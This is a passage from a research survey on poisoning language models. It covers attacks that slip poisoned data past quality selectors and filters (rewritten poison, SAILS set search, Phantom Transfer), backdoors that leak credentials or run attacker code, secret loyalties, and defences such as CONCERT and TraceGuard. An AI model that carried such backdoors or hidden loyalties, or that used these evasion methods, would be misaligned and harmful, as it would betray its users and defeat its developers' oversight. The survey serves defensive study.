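The derivation assumes that training has reached an exact minimum and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped). Neural networks don't meet these assumptions. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple classifier and were still informative for a small neural network. They also used the formula to design attacks on training sets.

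The Hessian of a large language model is too expensive to compute, so Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used a simpler calculation. If the model takes one ordinary training step on z with learning rate η, the loss on the target changes by about

−η ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. An example is useful if its gradient points in the same direction as the target's.

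Take a model with three parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and a target gradient of (3, 4, 0). Example A is clean and example B is poisoned.

| Example | Gradient | Product with the target | Estimated change in target loss | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0) | 6 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| B | (2, 2, 1) | 14 | −0.14 | 0.93 |

A selector that can keep only one example keeps B. If H is the identity matrix, Koh and Liang's formula gives −6 and −14, which ranks the examples in the same order. But training on B also changes the third parameter, which has no effect on the target loss. The score therefore doesn't reflect that change, even if the parameter controls a harmful behaviour.

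Xia and colleagues rank records by cosine because short answers tend to have larger gradients, so ranking by the dot product would favour them. They also adjust the calculation for Adam, the optimiser that most developers use. They kept the top 5% of about 270,000 instruction records, and training on these often produced a better model than training on the full set. The target set can be tiny, and for one benchmark it had only nine examples, one per language. When the target covers several skills, a record's score is its best match with any one of them, so a record can rank highly even if it is useless for the others.

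These scores also rate each example separately, although the effects of examples interact. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of how attackers might choose sets of poisoned examples, repeating the single most effective example could give an attack success rate of 0%. None of the influence and gradient scores in the study reliably predicted which sets would work. This is a problem for defenders too, because a set can be dangerous even if none of its examples has a suspicious score.

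### One hundred poisoned examples among 1,900 clean ones

Li and colleagues measured how quality selection affects a poisoned fine-tuning set. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and used DataMan to discard between 0% and 90% of the mixture. They then fine-tuned three chat models on what was left and gave each 330 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5.

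The table gives the results for Llama2-7B-Chat, which scored 1.13 before any fine-tuning. The researchers made the "rewritten" examples by revising openly harmful ones to score well with the selector.

| Data discarded | Openly harmful poison kept | Harm score | Rewritten poison kept | Harm score | Harm score, clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.42 | 100% | 2.55 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 30% | 3.92 | 100% | 2.45 | 2.33 |
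| 30% | 6% | 2.50 | 100% | 2.83 | 2.28 |
| 50% | 6% | 2.29 | 100% | 2.97 | 2.08 |
| 70% | 6% | 2.33 | 91% | 2.58 | 2.18 |
| 90% | 0% | 1.87 | 91% | 3.30 | 1.65 |

Selecting data by quality score works well against openly harmful examples. They tend to score low, probably because a model that rates writing quality also gives lower scores to dangerous content, and discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of the data removes 70 of the 100 harmful examples. Poisoned examples that look harmless score about the same as ordinary data, so a threshold that removed them would also remove a lot of good data.

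Strict filtering made the rewritten poison more concentrated. Removing 90% of the data left about 200 examples, 91 of them poisoned, which raised the poison rate from 5% to about 45%. The rewritten poison did little harm to this model before filtering (2.55, against 2.25 for clean data) but a great deal afterwards. The other two models were more easily affected. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 3.94 without filtering and 4.01 with 90% removed, compared with 2.74 and 1.73 for the clean runs.

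Poisoned examples that pass selection do not always make a model more harmful. The team also rewrote a set of harmless-looking examples, and at least 83% of them passed the strictest filter on every model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct then had a harm score of 1.63, slightly below its 1.69 with clean data.

Li and colleagues compared gradients and found that some high-quality examples push the model's parameters in much the same direction as openly harmful ones. A quality score cannot detect this because it measures the text, not its effect on the model. Two other quality selectors, QuRater and DEITA, also kept the rewritten examples at higher rates than the unmodified poison. The study tested only quality selection, whereas many developers also screen data for unsafe content. The researchers report that rewriting made the examples look less harmful to such screening too.

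### Suppliers who write for the selector

Ren and colleagues studied a dishonest data supplier who can run the buyer's selector, or a close copy, on their own records before submitting them. They measured enrichment, which is the poison rate after selection divided by the poison rate before it. If a selector keeps a fraction b of all records and a fraction S of the poisoned ones, then

E = S / b

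If E is above 1, poisoned records make up a larger share of the data after selection than before. When the selector keeps 15% of the pool, E can be at most 1/0.15, or 6.67, and it reaches that value only if the selector keeps every poisoned record.

| Intended behaviour | Selector | Enrichment | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | IFD | 6.07 | Refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
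| Refusing harmless requests | DEITA | 0.93 | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
| Stating false facts | DEITA | 3.64 | Score on a truthfulness test fell by 0.072 |
| Stating false facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | Score fell by 0.003 |
| Writing insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | Insecure answers rose from 0% to 57% |
| Writing insecure code | IFD | 0 | No poison reached training |

DEITA kept every poisoned code record. Poison made up 9–10% of the pool, so it must have made up at least 60% of the training set. The attacked models' scores on general knowledge and coding tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

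No selector was safe against everything. DEITA rejected most of the refusal poison but let all the code poison through, and IFD did roughly the reverse. A more capable scoring model did not help either. When the team ran IFD with larger and larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, enrichment of false facts rose from 2.84 to 7.04. (These runs kept only the top 5%, so the ceiling was 20.)

The refusal experiments are good evidence that selection itself raised the refusal rate. The adapted poison led to refusals in 19% of tests when an influence-based selector chose the training records, and in 1% when the researchers chose the same number at random from the same pool. The evidence from the false-fact experiments is weaker, because a similar random control showed no extra effect from the selector.

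The CONCERT defence has two parts, one of which is an audit of suppliers. Suppose a supplier provides 1,000 of 10,000 records and the selector keeps 1,500. If that supplier's records are of average quality, the selector should keep about 150 of them, give or take 11. A count of 900 would therefore be suspicious, but a supplier with excellent data would also have a high count. An attacker can spread the poison over several supplier accounts. With six accounts, the more sensitive version of the audit detected 48% of false-fact attacks and 34% of code attacks.

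The other part adds a second selector, chosen because its rankings agree least with those of the first. Each record gets the worse of its two ranks, and the buyer keeps the records that score best on this combined ranking. For example, a record in the top 1% on one selector but only the top 70% on the other is ranked at 70% and dropped. On a 32-billion-parameter model, this reduced enrichment from 6.67 to 0 for insecure code and from 3.59 to 0.67 for false facts. In one run, insecure answers fell from 56 out of 90 to none. CONCERT also kept about 90% or more of the valuable clean records that the original selector had found, while the second selector alone would have kept 51–60%.

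A second selector helps only if it does not also favour the poison. IFD and DEITA both favoured the false facts, for example, so pairing them would probably have given little protection. Ren and colleagues also let the attacker choose records by the two selectors' combined rank. This gave the attacker no advantage for code and raised the enrichment of false facts only from 0.44 to 0.56. They did not test an attacker who writes new records with both selectors in mind.

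### Inflating the price of data

Data markets and joint training projects use similar scores to decide whom to pay. One common score, the Shapley value, averages how much a participant's data improves the model when added to each possible group of other participants. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) simulated ten participants training an image classifier together. In one combination of dataset and model, the lowest-scoring participant rose to second place after adding a small batch of synthetic images to its training. In the other eight combinations, it finished between fourth and seventh.

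A standard defence that discards unusual updates caught this participant less often than random guessing would have. Some of the higher score may have been deserved, because the synthetic images covered classes that the participant's own data lacked, and in one setting the shared model's accuracy rose from 70% to 77%. In another setting, the manipulation lowered accuracy by four points.

Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, attacked a different measure of value: how much more likely a model is to label an example correctly if that example was in its training data. Sellers could raise this score by altering their images, without knowing which version of the score the buyer used or what the rest of the data looked like. Altering ten images of handwritten digits raised the average score by 0.62 from 0.01, while altering 1,000 raised it by 0.20.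 The altered images look odd to a person, but people are unlikely to inspect each one in a large market.

Sellers can also collect a larger total by splitting their data among several identities. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) discusses these "shell-company" attacks. The same tactic weakens CONCERT's supplier audit.

The examples used to judge value are another weak point. When Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added noise to the validation set in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, the Shapley values of the training examples shrank towards zero, although the training data had not changed. These four papers are relevant to poisoning because a buyer who used such scores to choose training data would accept data with inflated scores, though no harmful behaviour was planted in any of them.

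### A judge that knew the target

Some filters screen for poisoned examples directly. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built a text dataset that defeated almost every such filter they tried. They instructed one model to favour a subject and had it write short answers to the requests in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instruction examples. They then deleted answers that seemed to refer to the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom, and the main models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B.

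To measure the effect, the team asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country, depending on the subject. Models trained on clean answers hardly ever named the subject.

The researchers count 11 defences, one of which is a control that deletes 10% of the examples at random. Two compare word frequencies with those in a reference dataset. Two use GPT-5.1-mini as a judge, and one of these gives it a full description of the attack, including the subject and examples of what to look for. Another uses GPT-5.1-mini to paraphrase every answer. Four look for unusual groups of examples among the embeddings, and the last is a classifier trained on actual poison for the same four subjects.

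The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the subject after three of these treatments.

| Subject | Random removal | Judge told the subject | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed judge flagged only 1.4–5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the subject, although it removed every poisoned example from two other published attacks. The figure is low partly because the team had already used a similar judge to delete suspicious answers when making the data. Even so, the preference remained after two rounds of removing everything a judge could recognise, so it cannot depend only on a few obvious examples.

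Paraphrasing weakened most of the attacks without eliminating them. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate fell from 78% to 24% for Reagan and from 66% to 32% for Catholicism, although it rose for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates them. The trained classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely on the same model but left the other three at 34–56%.

It is unclear what carries the preference. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues write that "we don't actually know what the poison is". A plausible guess is that models learn in pretraining which phrasings go with which subjects, so a slight slant across thousands of answers can suggest the subject without naming it. Open-ended requests, which leave more room for a slant, produced much stronger poison than factual ones.

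The attack failed in several configurations. GPT-4.1 could not produce effective pro-Stalin data. Transfer to newer models was uneven. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, and Gemma-4-12B named Reagan only 6%. The team also built a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when a request mentioned Reagan, but the reverse worked much less well.

The most important limit of the attack is that its success depended on the poison rate. The main datasets were 100% poisoned and the backdoor dataset was half poisoned, but an equal mix of poisoned open-ended examples and clean ones had little effect. The attack is therefore a realistic threat from someone who supplies an entire fine-tuning dataset, but there is no evidence that it would work for someone who slips a few records into a large one.

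Questioning the finished model can catch poisoning that the filters missed. A judge that read the models' answers to direct questions flagged a problem in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. It did substantially worse on backdoored models.

### Patterns that effective poison may have to leave

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful about filtering. It argues that a small amount of poison can change a model trained on a much larger clean corpus only if the poisoned examples all push it in the same direction. For that, they must share something, such as a repeated phrase or a consistent mismatch between pictures and captions. An attacker can make each example look normal, but removing the shared pattern should also weaken the attack.

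TraceGuard looks for such patterns in collections of images with text. One of its six measures compares each image's caption with the captions of the ten most similar images. Another looks for phrases that recur across the corpus. The program ranks all the examples on each measure, looks for those near the top of several rankings, and calculates how many to remove without needing the poison rate as an input.

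Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. After retraining, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. Removing all the poison would have reduced the success rate to under 2%.

The TraceGuard paper also tests an attacker who knows how the filter works, and the results partly support its argument. One adapted attack got 99% of its poison past the filter, but adapting it had cut its success rate before filtering from 87% to 8%. Another lost less of its effectiveness. TraceGuard caught only 13% of its poison, and the attack still succeeded 16% of the time after filtering.

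TraceGuard has a more serious weakness at low poison rates. In tests on one attack, it missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. It also removes 5–10% of the data in clean single-source collections and 20% of the data in a clean mixture.

*Phantom Transfer* is consistent with the argument behind TraceGuard. The fine-tuned models learned a preference from the answers, so the answers must have had something in common. The classifier trained on real poison weakly detected it, identifying the source of an answer about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. But a filter like TraceGuard finds poison by its contrast with a clean majority, which a fully poisoned dataset lacks. Adding clean data would provide the contrast, but it would also weaken the attack.

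The two papers mostly cover different cases. TraceGuard applies to a developer who scrapes pictures and captions from many sources, a few of them hostile, while Phantom Transfer applies to one who buys a whole instruction dataset from a single supplier. But they conflict on whether a defender can expect to see the shared pattern with ordinary tools. For text, all four methods that searched the embeddings for unusual groups failed. TraceGuard cannot settle the question because most of its measures need an image to compare with the text.

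## How many poisoned examples it takes to teach a behaviour

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a simple backdoor to every size of model tested. Researchers used to describe the amount needed as a share of the training data, which suggested that large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text.

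### Seventy-two pretraining runs

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and text amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They trained every version three times, for a total of 72 runs.

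The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Their measure was perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here x₁ to x_N are the tokens of a text, and p is the probability a language model gives each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. Gibberish has a very high perplexity. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

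With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but its backdoor was about as strong. The backdoor also appeared after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

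Three counts are too few to locate the minimum number of poisoned documents needed. If that minimum rose from 120 for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, the final scores would look much the same. The similar timing makes a much steeper rise unlikely, at least up to 13 billion parameters.

### Language switching and fine-tuning

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the model changed language, was about the same at every poison rate once the models had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

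The team also resumed training from copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, and near the end. All three learned the backdoor after four batches of only poisoned examples. The amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made no visible difference.

When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. A model updates its weights once per batch, and they suspect that it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. This would favour an outside attacker, whose documents would be thinly scattered through the corpus anyway.

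In the fine-tuning experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the harmless instruction data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, showed the same pattern.

### An illustration of count and rate

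A toy model shows how clean data could fail to dilute a backdoor. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from a real network. Suppose that one weight, w, determines the probability p of the attacker's behaviour when the trigger is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ)

The weight w is the log-odds of the behaviour. It starts at −6, so the behaviour's probability p is initially about 0.25%. Each poisoned example raises w by η(1 − p), where the step size η is 0.1. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do not change w.

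| Poisoned examples seen | Chance of the behaviour when triggered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 35 | 7% |
| 70 | 50% |
| 170 | 90% |

The calculation does not use the amount of clean data, so the table is the same for a thousand clean examples or a trillion. The behaviour also appears rather suddenly. Half the number of examples needed for a 50% chance of the behaviour gives only a 7% chance, which may be why 100 documents failed in the pretraining runs while 250 worked well.

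Now suppose the attacker wants a broad preference with no trigger, such as favouring one politician in every conversation. Every training example now affects the weight. A poisoned example still raises it by η(1 − p), but a clean one lowers it by ηp. If poison makes up a share r of the data, the weight stops moving when the two effects balance:

r(1 − p) = (1 − r)p, which gives p = r

When 1% of the training examples are poisoned, the model ends up with about a 1% chance of showing the behaviour, whether that 1% is a hundred examples or a hundred million.

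This could explain why the success of Phantom Transfer, which planted a general preference, depended on the proportion of training examples that were poisoned. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000. A commenter on their follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, gave the same explanation, that clean data can counteract a general preference but not a backdoor whose trigger never appears in that data.

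The agreement between those two 40% mixtures is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a half-poisoned mixture had little effect and both may have been nearly harmless. Undiluted poison provides better evidence. A set of 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests made Gemma-3 name Catholicism more than half the time.

The toy model also predicts a 50% success rate for an even mixture, which is far too high. One likely reason is that the trained model had to generalise to the test question from a faint slant in the answers it learned from.

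General damage to a model is another effect that researchers describe by rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with matched clean models. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the training loss changed smoothly with the poison rate, a would be 2. A little poison would move the parameters in proportion to ε, and near a minimum the loss grows with the square of the distance moved. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare, extreme examples in the clean data. The experiment does not separate rate from count, because at any given point in training a higher rate also means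 more poisoned tokens.

### Where the illustration fails

In the toy model, the trigger has its own weight. Real examples share features, so clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users with one particular name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if the user had that name, and never otherwise.

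The longer training did not cause this, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. In a training set of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the fine-tuned model can associate German with either. The task is a much larger part of the input, so it gets most of the association. An ordinary test question contains the name but no number task, so the model answers in English. Clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The share of the behaviour that transfers is

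L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

- n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.
- q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one.
- a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger.

With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%. With the same clean data but only 500 poisoned examples, L is 25%. Even unlimited clean data cannot raise L above 1/(1 + c/n_p), where n_p is the number of poisoned examples. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones to learn the behaviour.

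The clean data had to resemble the poison. When general instruction data replaced the number lists, the German rate stayed at 0%. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets already provided a suitable contrast, with one refusal of an untriggered harmful request for every poisoned example. A poisoned dataset that a company buys can therefore look harmless when tested alone and become dangerous when mixed with the company's own examples.

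The toy model's weight also never fades, whereas further clean training gradually weakens many real backdoors, so the spacing of poisoned examples may matter. In the number experiments, adding clean data lowered the success rate again once batches averaged less than one poisoned example.

The effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples also depends on batch size. *Pick Your Poison* doubled the clean data while keeping the same few poisoned examples. When each update used the whole dataset, the attack success rate fell to 0%. When training used small batches, as most developers do, the rate reached up to 71%, though it varied widely between runs. Doubling the clean data roughly halves each poisoned example's influence on an update that averages over the whole dataset. With small batches, the model instead takes about twice as many steps per pass, and each poisoned example keeps its full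 influence on the update for its batch. The rule that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data may partly result from training in small batches.

The toy model also omits model size, although larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. In the main pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, model size and clean data increased together, so the number of poisoned examples needed could have stayed constant because two effects cancelled out. Extra clean text might weaken the backdoor slightly while extra parameters strengthen it. The runs with half and double the data are a partial check, but only for the two smallest models.

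Even when an attack uses a trigger, the proportion of poisoned examples can matter as well as their number. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on poisoned human preference data, in which a triggered backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

### Same count, different examples

Some poisoned examples are much more effective than others, a difference that neither count nor rate captures. *Pick Your Poison* held the model, clean data, trigger, behaviour and poison count fixed, and varied only which requests the attacker chose to poison. The attack success rate on LLaMA-3-8B ranged from 3% to 80%.

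The researchers started with a pool of 800 or 900 requests, poisoned between two and five of them, and mixed these with 100 or 200 clean examples. They fine-tuned the model for 50 passes and tested it on new requests that contained the trigger. There were too many possible sets of poisoned requests to test them all, so the researchers built a search program called SAILS. It fine-tunes the model on 500 random sets and trains a small language model to predict a set's success from its text. In each later round, the program uses this predictor to score 500,000 sets, tests ten of them (mostly the highest-ranked) by fine-tuning the model, and updates the predictor with the results.

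| Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | SAILS with 1,500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 4 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Giving a destructive command | 5 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 2 | 28% | 52% | 67% |

The best method based on influence scores reached 58%, 68% and 41% with the same number of tests. Such scores don't account for interactions between examples, which were strong here. For the refusal task, a set built by adding the most useful example at each step reached 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that were strongest individually reached only 49% together. Good sets tended to cover varied topics and use open-ended requests with long expected answers. Open-ended requests also made the strongest poison for Phantom Transfer.

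These counts are not directly comparable with the 250 documents. The model saw each poisoned example 50 times, so four examples meant 200 exposures, whereas a pretraining document may appear only once. The poison rates were also much higher, at roughly 2–5%.

The search is practical for small fine-tuning jobs but takes far too much compute for pretraining, since every test requires a full training run. An attacker can save some of that compute by training a predictor on small jobs and using it to choose examples for larger ones. For jobs with 900 or 1,000 clean examples, sets of five or nine examples chosen this way succeeded 58–80% of the time, compared with averages of 20–34% for random sets. The method also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a public fine-tuning service. Two chosen examples among 200 clean ones succeeded 72% of the time, compared with an average of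 16% for random pairs.

Sets chosen for one model were less reliable on others. For two of the behaviours, sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B beat random ones on six of nine other models, and for the third, they did so on only four. Still, a developer who tests a few random poisoned sets and sees little effect has measured only a typical attack, and the worst attack might have a much larger effect.

### Whether harder objectives need more poison

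Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a harder behaviour, in which a command-line agent downloads and runs an attacker's program whenever a trigger appears. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that included documents stating this rule in ordinary prose, then turned the models into agents with clean post-training. A test prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the download-and-run command.

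With 250 documents, the success rate was 0% at all three model sizes. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4%. With 50,000, it was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle-sized one and 0.8% for the largest. These were single runs, and the results were erratic.

The two studies' documents also differed in length. Hu and colleagues' figures imply about 200 tokens per document, compared with about 1,680 in the gibberish experiments. 2,500 of their documents therefore contain slightly more poisoned tokens than the earlier 250, yet they had almost no effect, so document length does not explain the gap. Behavioural complexity is one possible cause. Another is that the gibberish backdoor did not have to survive post-training before it was measured.

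If an attacker needed 50,000 documents, the comment campaign that Graf and colleagues simulated would have to grow 200-fold, to about 38 million pages and 1.3 million posted comments, which would make it much harder to hide.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used fine-tuning for a more direct comparison. They trained Qwen-2.5 models to encourage political violence when a user held extreme views favouring one politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The training file had about 60,000 conversations. Some showed similar users without the extreme views, or the same situation with a different politician, and in those the assistant refused. The model showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions. A simple backdoor that gave a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, trained with the same settings, reached 100% after 896 examples.

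The researchers attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, which is plausible because the model has to recognise a kind of person and a political interest. But the ratio of 60,000 to 896 does not measure how much harder the loyalty is to teach, because the larger file also had to teach the model when not to show it. A model trained only on the positive examples showed the loyalty slightly more often (77%), but also in 22% of cases where the user lacked the extreme views.

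Dilution made little difference even for this complicated objective. Lamerton and Roger kept the number of exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000 and added ordinary conversations to bring the poison rate to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of tests respectively, differences small enough to be noise. This fits the toy model, because ordinary conversations rarely contain the situation that activates the loyalty, so training on them does not counteract it.

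The loyalties that worry researchers most are broader. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, describes three attacks:

- A model pursues a hidden goal all the time, such as advancing one person's interests and passing the same loyalty on to later models.
- A model pursues such a goal only after it sees a password.
- A password removes a model's safeguards, so that it helps with anything its user asks.

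According to the note, the third attack is the easiest to carry out and the least worrying, though it may be much harder to defend against. The fine-tuning backdoor of Souly and colleagues, which made a model comply with harmful requests, is a small version of this attack. The other two attacks require a model to plan, and the note describes them as potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors.

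In the toy model, a broad preference needs a large share of the data. An always-active loyalty would too if it affected ordinary answers, but it might not if the model acts on it only when a rare opportunity arises. Such a model gives normal answers to normal requests, so training on those requests would do little to remove the loyalty. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defences against backdoors and secret loyalties, says it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could teach such a strategy, because an attacker who plants web pages has little control over what the model learns from them and a sophisticated loyalty may require precise changes.

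In the post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov and colleagues propose measuring the "mass" of a poison, meaning how much it makes a dataset differ from a normal one, and the "sophistication" of an objective, meaning how hard it is to train into a model. Researchers could then test whether harder objectives need more mass. Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet predict the smallest amount of poison needed to achieve a given objective.

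Neither the amount of poison nor the difficulty of an objective has a unit yet. Counting examples treats a short comment and a long document as equal. Counting tokens corrects for length but ignores the choice of examples, which can matter enormously. Both measures are hard to apply to Phantom Transfer, because every example in its main datasets was poisoned yet looked almost normal. If researchers define difficulty as the amount of poison an objective requires, harder objectives need more poison by definition, so experiments can't test whether they do.

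A commenter on the post objected that difficulty also depends on the model. The commenter argued that a model incapable of scheming can't be made to scheme for an attacker with any amount of poison, while a more capable model might need only a little. Experiments on small models could therefore overestimate the poison needed for larger ones. The evidence on size is mixed. Hu and colleagues trained their three models on the same corpus, with 0.1% poison and a trigger that occurs naturally in file paths. The success rate rose from 13% for the smallest model to 93% for the largest. By contrast, the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied took hold about 70% of the time whether the model had 1.5 billion parameters or 32 billion.

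## Whether the behaviour survives later training and appears in use

A model can learn the attacker's behaviour in pretraining and still never show it to a user. Developers then train the model on clean data, which can weaken the behaviour. They also put the model into a chat or agent format that probably differs from the poison's. A backdoor also does nothing until its trigger appears in a request or in something else the model reads.

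### What clean training does to a backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of one clean training step with nearly the same calculation that LESS uses to select data. Let L_b measure how badly the model predicts the attacker's behaviour when the trigger is present, so that a low L_b means a strong backdoor. One clean step changes L_b by about

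−η G_b · G_c

where η is the learning rate, G_b is the gradient of L_b, and G_c is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. If the two gradients point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, it weakens the backdoor, and if they are perpendicular, it has almost no effect. The estimate is good for one small step, and post-training takes thousands.

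One study tested agents that fix software bugs. The attacker used poisoned examples to train a backdoor into the model before the developer received it, and all of the developer's training data was clean. At first, the agent sent a file of credentials to the attacker in every test with the trigger. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was 8% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% for one with 7 billion and 7% for one with 30 billion. After subsequent reinforcement learning on bug-fixing tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

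Before the clean training, the gradients had pointed in opposing directions at all three sizes, which fits the large drop. The backdoor's initial strength also mattered. Among variants of one model with similar gradients, the weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. An attacker who prepares for later training can therefore do much better. The backdoor in the team's own prepared version of the 7-billion-parameter model still succeeded 76% of the time at the end. Ordinary methods that stop a model from forgetting old skills can also preserve a backdoor, according to *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025).

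### Four objectives at 0.1%

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) began the research on whether pretraining poison lasts with *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, which first appeared in 2024. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. The poison imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, in five formats other than the developer's, which an outsider would not know. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

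| Objective | Trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

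Even before safety training, the poisoned models could not answer harmful requests coherently and often produced nonsense when the trigger was present, so safety training does not explain their failure on these requests. They had received only about 5% of the usual pretraining for their design, so a fully trained model might learn the behaviour.

The gibberish backdoor also survived at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as normally as clean ones.

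### A backdoor that emerges during clean training

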